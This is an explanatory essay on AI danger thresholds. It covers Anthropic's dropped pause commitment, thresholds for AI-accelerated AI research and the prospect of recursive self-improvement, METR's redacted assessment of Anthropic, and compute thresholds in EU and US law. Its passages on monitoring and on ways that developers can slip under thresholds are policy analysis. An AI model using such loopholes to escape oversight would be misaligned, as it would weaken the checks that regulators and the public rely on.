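### What happens when a threshold binds

A promise to stop at a danger threshold is easy to keep while every model is far below it. Anthropic's policy once committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which meant pausing if the safeguards were not ready. The February 2026 revision ended this as a unilateral commitment.

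Anthropic's main reason was that safety is "a collective action problem" in which the total risk depends on what several developers do, so a pause by one developer would achieve little.

Critics can fairly reply that Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023 and could have foreseen the expense of stopping. By Quinn's standard for the self-torturer, a person should depart from a plan because of facts they did not anticipate, but not because of a temptation to go on that they expected. Anthropic could answer that it did not anticipate how long the industry would go without binding common rules. That would be a new fact, but it supports changing the promise only if pausing alone would achieve little, and Anthropic has a financial interest in concluding that it would.

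A company may revise its own rules to strengthen them. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise its framework, partly because the existing one did not cover training thoroughly enough. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described new requirements for security and monitoring during training that went beyond the existing framework. But Stelling and colleagues found that several companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell weakening from sensible adaptation when companies did not explain their changes. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but a company can reduce its risk of a fine by loosening the framework first.

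### Treating an uncertain model as over the line

Both companies acted before they knew whether their model had crossed the threshold. A simple calculation supports this. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous enough to cause a disaster without extra safeguards, *L* the loss if that happens and *c* the cost of safeguards that would prevent it. The safeguards are worth having if

*p* × *L* > *c*

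If the disaster would cost 1,000 times as much as the safeguards, the safeguards are worthwhile whenever *p* is above 0.1%. A company only has to decide whether the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is too large to ignore. The same default works when the threshold is too vague for further testing to settle whether the model has crossed it.

The safeguards can also produce false alarms. Anthropic's classifiers can block legitimate questions from biologists. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt ordinary work, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to hacking. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

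Steady progress makes many of these false alarms less wasteful than they look. Even if Opus 4 did not need the ASL-3 safeguards, a model released within the next year or so probably did, so the company introduced them early and gained practice in running them. This defence is weaker when a threshold requires a company to stop development, because a needless pause is much more disruptive than a needless classifier.

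Higher costs also give companies an incentive to conclude that they can rule out the danger. In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 because its test results were ambiguous. Six months later, with an uplift of 1.97 against a signal of 2, it concluded that Opus 4.5 did not need the next level of safeguards. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, called this choice non-trivial. There were reasons for it, since the trial was only a proxy and the plans still contained 5.8 critical failures on average. But the standard of "sufficiently far below" also has borderline cases, and a company can interpret it more generously as safeguards become more expensive.

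A company could limit this freedom by fixing the margin in advance. For example, it could require the next level of safeguards whenever the upper end of a trial's 95% range is above 2. With ten people per group and the same assumed spread of scores as before, Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 would have needed those safeguards, but Sonnet 3.7 would not, since its range ends at about 1.8. A larger trial narrows the range, so a company that believed its model was safe would have a reason to pay for one. But even with 100 people per group, the range for Opus 4.5 would run from about 1.8 to 2.2, so the company would still have to add the safeguards.

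## Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

The thresholds for weapons and hacking describe what one model can do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, and these depend largely on how fast successive models improve. If models do more and more of the work of building their successors, each new model may arrive a little sooner than the last without any of them seeming like a sudden jump in capability. The end point would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little or no human work.

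Faster progress would make other risks worse too. Anterola and colleagues point out that defences may not keep up with the threats from newer models, and that new models might become harder to understand.

### From a junior researcher's job to the rate of progress

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic set a threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The test is easy to picture because managers know what a junior researcher does, but the word "fully" makes it a poor warning of faster research. Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 hours and AI can do 90 of them almost instantly. The project now takes a tenth of the time, but the model has not fully automated the job because the researcher still has to do the other 10 hours. A company could therefore speed up its research greatly while all its models stayed below the threshold.

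By April 2026 Anthropic had a threshold for the speed-up itself, which Anterola and colleagues quote. The threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", compared with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff, extra computing power or a general rise in productivity, explains much of the doubling.

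Anthropic explained in a note that doubling the rate of progress means making two years' normal progress in one year. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods that use it three times as efficiently, the combined gain is ninefold. Yearly gains multiply, so two such years' progress in one would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic also warned that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

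*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold in the policy that took effect in July 2026 as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. Anyone with the data can calculate that past rate, although they still have to choose which period counts. The April baseline was instead an estimate of how fast Anthropic would be moving today without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

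### Twice as fast for a year or five times as fast for three months

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 sets the threshold at a "generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. As an example, it gives the step from o1 to o3 happening in four weeks, which implies that the original step took 20 weeks. Even this example is debatable, because OpenAI announced o3 about 14 weeks after it released o1-preview, but about 19 weeks passed between the full releases of o1 and o3.

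Google DeepMind's version gives no number. It applies when people have used a model to speed up AI development and, as a result, progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

Anterola and colleagues treat the twofold and fivefold thresholds as equal in extra progress, if "several months" means three. A company that moves at twice its normal rate for 12 months makes 24 months' progress, and one that moves at five times its normal rate for 3 months makes 15 months' progress, so both end up 12 months ahead of their old trend. OpenAI's fivefold threshold takes more advanced AI to trigger, because the gain has to come sooner. Anterola and colleagues propose it as a minimum that all three companies have in effect already accepted. Under it, a model crosses the line if it makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

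A minimum threshold that everyone can accept also gives a late warning. A company that progressed at double its old rate for five years would end up five years ahead of its old trend without ever crossing the fivefold threshold. A fivefold speed-up would also be hard to miss. If the normal rate is 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, a company would have to gain 17.5 points in three months. That is more than twice what OpenAI gained in the roughly eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Anterola and colleagues let companies set stricter thresholds of their own, as Anthropic has done.

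### Measuring the rate

The proposed test needs a measure of capability, a normal rate and a rule for deciding when a model has departed from that rate. Anterola and colleagues prefer the ECI as the measure because researchers can keep adding harder benchmarks to it, whereas METR's time horizon was running out of hard tasks.

Let *C*ₙ be the score of a company's *n*th frontier model and *t*ₙ its release date. For this purpose, a model counts as frontier only if it scores higher than all the company's earlier ones. The rate of progress since the model *k* places earlier is

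*r* = (*C*ₙ − *C*ₙ₋ₖ) / (*t*ₙ − *t*ₙ₋ₖ)

The normal rate, *r*₀, is the slope of a line through the company's scores in some fixed earlier period. The company has crossed the threshold if *r*/*r*₀ is at least 5 and the two models came out at least three months apart.

Each model should be compared with the most recent model that is at least three months older. For a company that releases a frontier model every 35 days, that is the third one back, so *k* = 3. The simplest choice, *k* = 1, would compare each model with the one before it. Those two models would always be less than three months apart, so the company could never cross the threshold however fast it progressed.

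Going further back also makes the measurement more reliable. Suppose each score could be off by 2.5 points in either direction, and the errors are independent. The difference between two scores is then uncertain by about 3.5 points either way. Over 35 days, that makes the annual rate uncertain by about 37 points, more than twice the normal rate. Over 105 days, the uncertainty falls to about 12 points a year.

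A company could still avoid crossing the threshold by delaying a model's release, since a later release date lowers the measured rate. Anterola and colleagues would rather use the date when a model became available inside the company, which may require outside auditors.

The test detects only changes in the speed of progress. A company whose models improved by 16 points every year for decades would never trigger it, even if those models became extremely dangerous. The test can therefore only supplement the thresholds for particular abilities.

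### Why the baseline must stay fixed

Suppose a company's rate of progress rises by 15% every quarter. After four quarters, it is 1.15⁴ ≈ 1.75 times what it was at the start.

| Quarters since the start | Compared with the starting rate | Compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.75 times | 1.75 times |
| 5 | 2.01 times | 1.75 times |
| 8 | 3.06 times | 1.75 times |
| 12 | 5.35 times | 1.75 times |

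An analyst who always compares the rate of progress with last year's will get 1.75 every time and never report a doubling. The rate is double the fixed starting rate after five quarters and more than five times it within three years.

The baseline period also affects when a company would cross the threshold. Until early 2026, Anthropic's policy used average progress between 2018 and 2024, whereas OpenAI's uses 2024 alone. Either fixed period works better than a moving one, but if progress had already sped up by 2024, OpenAI's baseline is higher and a company would cross the threshold later under it.

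### The Mythos calculation

Anterola and colleagues applied their formula to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026. They read the scores off a chart of Anthropic's version of the ECI, which uses different benchmarks from Epoch AI's, so the figures are approximate.

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 145 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 152 |
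| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026 | 161 |

Opus 4.6 was only 61 days older than Mythos Preview, so the comparison goes back to Opus 4.5. The gain was 16 points in 134 days:

*r* = 16 / 134 × 365 = 43.6 points a year

For the normal rate they used the period from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the score rose from 122 to 138 in 357 days. That gives *r*₀ = 16.4 points a year, and

*r*/*r*₀ = 43.6 / 16.4 = 2.66

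Mythos Preview was therefore far below a threshold of 5. Comparing it with Opus 4.6 would have raised the ratio to 3.29, still below the threshold. Small errors in reading the chart would not change the conclusion either, since a gain of 14 or 18 points would give a ratio of 2.3 or 3.0.

All these ratios are above 2, the figure in Anthropic's threshold. But the gain covered little more than four months, and a single unusual model can produce a steep line between two points. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives ratios of 1.86 and 4.28 for the same model, depending on the starting point chosen for the new trend. It also cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new class of models larger than the Opus models. If extra computing power caused the jump, later models might return to a slower pace. Anthropic's next release, Claude Opus 4.7, landed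 about one point above the old trend line, compared with almost six points for Mythos Preview. But Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, so its result is weak evidence about the company's fastest progress.

Mythos Preview also had little time to help. The formula measures progress made before the newest model existed, so any speed-up from that model's work would appear only in its successors. Anterola and colleagues think this delay should make the threshold easy for companies to accept. It is also a reason not to wait for the formula before taking precautions.

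### METR's review of the staff survey

Outsiders began examining Anthropic's evidence before the company's threshold became a pressing concern. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff who used Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic also relied on internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration, neither of which the public could see.

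METR found in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey had too few participants, and its questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also found that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". More basically, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research greatly before it could automate it fully.

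METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in key fields by itself, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone.

### Why faster staff do not mean equally faster progress

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were contributing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, a figure it called "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that a researcher's total output more than doubled, though others at METR disagreed.

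Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in productivity with Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that, taken literally, this would make AI as useful as letting every technical employee do all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The post called that very unlikely. In informal Slack polls by October, Anthropic staff put the gain from their best internal model at about 12-fold on average, but they voted with emoji reactions, and METR gave the result little weight.

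Even if such figures were accurate, they would not mean that progress had sped up by the same factor. In Cotra's simple account, an AI model's capability depends on both computing power and methods, and AI research assistants mainly improve the methods. In Anthropic's example, each contributes a threefold gain in a normal year. To reach an 81-fold gain while computing power still grows threefold, methods have to improve 27-fold, which is three years' worth of improvement (3 × 3 × 3) in one year.

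Better methods, in turn, need researchers and computing power for their experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power stays the same, researchers have to do 3² = 9 times as much work to triple the rate. In general, if AI multiplies their work by *L*, this version of the model gives

speed-up in progress = (1 + √*L*) / 2

In the model, researchers who do twice as much work speed up progress by only about 1.2 times, while a fourfold gain gives 1.5 times and a twelvefold gain about 2.2 times. Cotra estimates that doubling progress now requires researchers to do roughly ten times as much work, because faster researchers also use up the easy ideas faster. The estimate is very uncertain, but the model shows why Anthropic's threshold cannot rest on a staff survey. It also implies that if AI has doubled progress, researchers must be doing much more than twice as much work.

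### The August report and a figure of 1.97

In August 2026 Anthropic published another risk report. Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's products, and Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

Anthropic's exact words were "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company was less definite in a private version that METR read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less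 than two".

By coincidence, Claude Opus 4.5 also reached 1.97 against a signal of 2 in the virus trial, and this figure was again too imprecise to show whether the true value was above or below 2. Anthropic's public wording accurately described its central estimate, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close that estimate was to the threshold.

A single index can also miss the ability that matters most for this threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz described a system called Model 2, which had only a small lead on Anthropic's capability index but a larger one on a test of how well it could substitute for researchers.

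### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR carried out a much closer examination between August 12 and October 29. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The data covered unreleased Anthropic models, which METR did not try itself. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

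METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures.

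| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other choices, such as how to model benchmark difficulty, lower the bottom of the range to 1.1, and METR found that most of these choices fit the data about equally well.

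METR offered two explanations for the much lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which could make the comparison with them misleading. As a rough check, the best public ECI score from any company rose 28 points in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and another 24 points in the 15 months to November 2026. The second rate is about 1.7 times the first, although this comparison uses only three data points.

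*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) traces how the estimate rose within weeks from at least 1.5 in one of Anthropic's system cards to about 1.7 in another and 1.9 in METR's assessment. The newer, unreleased models make a lasting change in speed more likely. From the public models alone, an observer could argue that progress jumped once with Mythos Preview and then continued at its old rate. Outsiders who rely on public releases may therefore be among the last to see that a company has crossed this kind of threshold.

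METR also had to estimate how much of the speed-up came from AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a cause. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, but METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

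A change in the rate of progress is not enough to identify its cause. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined, apparently because of reasoning models. A new way to train models can therefore speed up progress even when research isn't automated.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, where researchers told METR of only "signs of life".

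The next change may be harder to measure because Anthropic's models are getting close to the maximum score on more and more of its benchmarks. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' research abilities are growing quickly and also becoming harder to measure.

### The missing evidence

Readers cannot check METR's central conclusion, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the material that METR saw but could not describe included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

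Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other AI developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much.

Anthropic has a serious reason to withhold some of its evidence, because publishing a recipe for faster AI research could bring about the danger the threshold is meant to detect. Redactions also protect the company's commercial secrets, and the public cannot tell which purpose a particular redaction served. A regulator with access to the full evidence could check it without making it public. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company.

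### Had Anthropic crossed its line?

Three answers were public by early November. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as its assessment. In the review, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold" by that date.

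Anthropic wrote that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The statement appeared in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. The third answer came from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra concluded from the assessment and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

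The disagreement is partly statistical. If the upper half of METR's interval follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that the true value of Anthropic's index is above 2. This leaves room to argue that Anthropic has not reached the threshold, if that requires firm proof of a doubling, but anyone who wants a safe margin below it can argue that Anthropic lost that margin months ago. In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. By that standard, an estimate of 1.97 in August would have been more than enough to treat the threshold as reached.

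Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold can also depend on which baseline the wording uses. Suppose progress has exactly doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed. Without AI, the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old rate, so AI has made it 2 / 1.2 = 1.67 times as fast. That is below the threshold under the April wording, which compares the present rate with what Anthropic would expect without AI's help. The July wording compares the present rate with the past rate, so the company would be exactly at the threshold. This calculation assumes that AI contributed nothing to the old rate, and METR's 80% was only a guess.

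The July wording is also complicated by its reference to the *fastest* sustained rate in the past. METR noted that Anthropic's progress had been relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which could exaggerate the later speed-up. For example, 26 points a year is 1.9 times a normal rate of 13.6 (the slope of Anthropic's own trend line through Opus 4.6), but only 1.6 times the rate of 16.4 in the Mythos calculation.

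Anthropic meets the first condition if it either observes a doubling or expects one, so it has already met the condition if it thinks it will probably reach a doubling soon. Its phrase "may imminently meet" is consistent with not having met the condition only if "may" means that the company does not yet think a doubling is likely.

These disputes are much narrower than the one about when AI will count as AGI, where answers differ by a decade or more. METR, Anthropic and Cotra disagree about whether Anthropic crossed the threshold by July, by early November or not quite yet. The threshold has borderline cases, and Anthropic was one for at least several months, but defining the threshold with a number and a fixed baseline narrowed the disagreement to months.

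### Who decides and what crossing requires

Anthropic decides whether it has met its own threshold. METR can publish a different opinion and disclose that Anthropic removed evidence, but it cannot overrule the company. Its access also depends on Anthropic's cooperation. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

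Anthropic doesn't have to stop when it crosses the line, because it has dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Its promise to delay models able to automate AI research applies only if every competitor with such models can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, so a single competitor that can't releases Anthropic from the promise. Anthropic must still publish its risk reports, and METR's term "early warning" fits this role.

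The other two companies attach different duties to their thresholds. OpenAI's fivefold speed-up belongs to its Critical level, so crossing it requires safeguards even during development. Google DeepMind links its threshold to the third level of its security measures. Those measures address the theft of a model able to speed up AI research, but do little about the speed-up inside the company.

So far, the clearest practical effect of Anthropic's threshold has been disclosure. Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani (2026) observed in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the public has learned about AI's risks mainly from the companies themselves. Because Anthropic had written down a figure, METR could compare the company's private estimates with it, and Anthropic had to tell investors how close it was to that figure. Investors can sue over a material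 misstatement in an S-1, so Anthropic has a stronger reason to be accurate there than in a voluntary report.

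## Legal thresholds counted in computing power

METR spent eleven weeks estimating how fast one company was improving its models, and people still disagreed about the result. Lawmakers wanted a test that any company could apply to its own models without such an investigation. Most chose training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

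### Why lawmakers count operations

The clearest explanation is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the European Union's AI Act. The Commission thought it infeasible to list every ability that makes a model general-purpose, and it wanted conditions that companies could check easily. Compute combines the size of a model and the amount of its training data in one number. For many language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

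*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A company can also calculate the total from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. If 10,000 chips can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at half that speed, they reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 23 days and 10²⁶ in about 231.

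Companies can estimate how much computing power a model's training will use before it starts, because they have to reserve the chips in advance, but they can test the model's abilities only once it exists.

### The lines in force and in proposals

| Rule | Line (FLOP) | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notice to the Commission, risk assessment, incident reports, security | Enforceable since August 2026 |
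| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the federal government on training and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Public reports on new models; for large developers, a published safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | For large developers, a published safety framework and incident reports | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
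| Federal FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | 10²⁶ | For large developers, a published safety framework and yearly outside audits | Bill |

The American rules also set revenue thresholds. California's heavier duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described an earlier federal bill, from 2025, that also used a computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

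In the EU, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its provider, the company that puts it on the market, can show otherwise. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold, which can be before training begins. To contest the classification, the provider may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but not that safeguards make it safe. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

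A threshold measured in computing power still leaves some borderline cases. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a company that honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used between 5.6 × 10²⁴ and 1.04 × 10²⁵.

### Ten modifications of 20%

Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then improves it ten times, using 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP (20% of the original amount) each time. The total passes 10²⁶ FLOP at the eighth improvement, although each improvement uses less than a tenth of that amount. California adds the steps together this way. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would too, as its July text includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total.

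The EU reaches the same result for a model's original provider. The Commission treats everything the provider does after the large pre-training run, which builds the model's general abilities, as work on the same model. It expects the provider to track the total computing power used.

But the count restarts when a company pre-trains a new model from scratch. A company could therefore release a long series of models, each trained from scratch with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and each better than the last because of improved methods, without ever reaching the American threshold.

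Under a separate EU rule, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified model, with legal duties for it, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) stresses that this rule never applies to the original provider. If an outside company makes the ten improvements, whether it becomes the provider depends on how it measures them.

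| Way of measuring | Result | One-third line crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| Each modification against the original model | 20% every time | Never |
| Each modification against the latest version | 20% at first, 7% by the tenth | Never |
| All modifications together against the original | 40% after two, 200% after ten | At the second |

The Commission does not explicitly tell companies to add modifications together. It refers to "the modification" in the singular and compares it with the original model, which supports the first row of the table. But the rule's purpose supports the last row. The Commission set the threshold at a third because it expects that much extra training to change a model significantly, and ten steps that together triple the total compute could change it at least as much.

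The Commission also calls the figure an "indicative criterion" and promises to assess cases individually, so it could still treat a company that splits up its work as a provider. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Until it does, it remains unclear whether a company's second modification counts. The American medical-device guidance is clearer, because under it manufacturers should measure changes from the version the regulator last cleared.

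Adding up each company's modifications would not help if ten companies made one each. The final model would have used three times the original compute, but no company would have crossed the one-third threshold.

The rule is also oddly stricter for a modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original compute. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is then a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. In the example, the first modification uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is well below the limit of 1.33 × 10²⁵ for a company that knows the original figure but would make a company that does not know it a provider.

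### How compute and ability come apart

Later training stages can add a lot of ability with little compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, on a base model that used 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula above, training the base model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Reinforcement learning then brought R1 roughly level with OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming, and total training compute stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than it used for the weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5.

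In distillation, developers train a model on the answers of a more capable "parent" model. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1, to improve several much smaller models. The Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the parent toward the smaller model's total. For the 10²⁵ threshold, it does count the operations used to generate non-public training data, but these are usually a small fraction of the parent's training compute. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in 2025 by passing a version of the RAISE Act that also covered models distilled from frontier models, if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

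Training compute also leaves out the computing a model does while it answers. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem at each attempt, the attempts are independent, and a program can check the answers. With 50 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. These attempts use 50 times as much computing as a single attempt, but the model's training compute stays the same.

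Better methods have a larger effect over time. If they make training three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, a result that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 takes 10²⁶ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, in 2026. Developers could then train a model as capable as one that crossed every threshold in the table in 2023 without crossing any of them. The thresholds are fixed baselines, but the ability they correspond to would rise every year.

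### A first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued for compute thresholds because compute tends to rise with ability and therefore with risk, companies can estimate it before training, and outsiders can check it. Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so a high threshold spares small companies and most academics. Heim and Koessler recommended using the threshold only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Regulators should then decide on safeguards by examining what those models can do.

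Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research lab, criticized the thresholds the same year in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. In one of her examples, Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a much larger model released a year earlier, in 2023. From their published sizes and training data, the formula gives about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon, so the better model took about a fifth as much compute. Hooker preferred thresholds that change with the field and combine compute with other measures of risk.

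R1 supports Hooker's criticism, since a threshold of 10²⁵ operations missed one of the strongest models of its time. Supporters of the threshold can answer that R1 came out four months after o1-preview. If new abilities usually appear first in models that use a lot of compute, regulators can still use the threshold to learn that an ability has arrived, even if models trained with less compute soon reproduce it. This is a reasonable defence of the threshold as a warning system, but it does not justify exempting those later models from examination, because a dangerous ability is no safer in a model that took less compute to train.

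To avoid relying too much on compute, Toh and Jain (2026) suggest in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* sorting AI systems into tiers by several indicators, including compute and tests for dangerous abilities. Each system would go in the highest tier that any indicator supports. High compute alone could then bring a model under stricter rules, and a model with low compute could still face them if tests found dangerous abilities.

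European governments have worried more that the threshold would cover too many models than too few. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the compute threshold as a Commission priority, but listed work on the broader criteria for systemic risk as postponed. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that, by April, tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ within months and the Commission had not committed to a change. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but Toh and Jain still gave 10²⁵ as its threshold in September.

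Raising the compute threshold would exempt models that are no longer remarkable, but also more models that reach dangerous abilities with little compute. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a federal official would review the 10²⁶ threshold at least every two years, taking better algorithms into account, but could only raise it. If better algorithms let companies build equally dangerous models with less compute, the threshold would need to fall.

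### A frontier that moves every year

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, avoid a fixed number. They want independent auditors to examine frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. If *S*(*t*) is the best score on some capability index at time *t*, measured in years, a model with score *C* is on the frontier when

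*C* ≥ *S*(*t* − 1)

This is a moving baseline. If the best score rises by 14 points a year, as it did on Epoch AI's index after reasoning models appeared, the cut-off stays 14 points below the best model. GPT-5 scored 150 and was on the frontier when it came out in August 2025. It has since dropped out of the category, although its capabilities haven't changed. If progress stopped for a year, the cut-off would catch up with the best model, and every model even slightly behind would drop out too.

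The definition makes sense for deciding where to send a limited number of auditors. The leading companies are the most likely to produce abilities that nobody has studied, and a moving cut-off does not need constant amendment. But the definition would be a bad way to decide when a model has become safe enough to ignore, particularly if anyone can download its weights.

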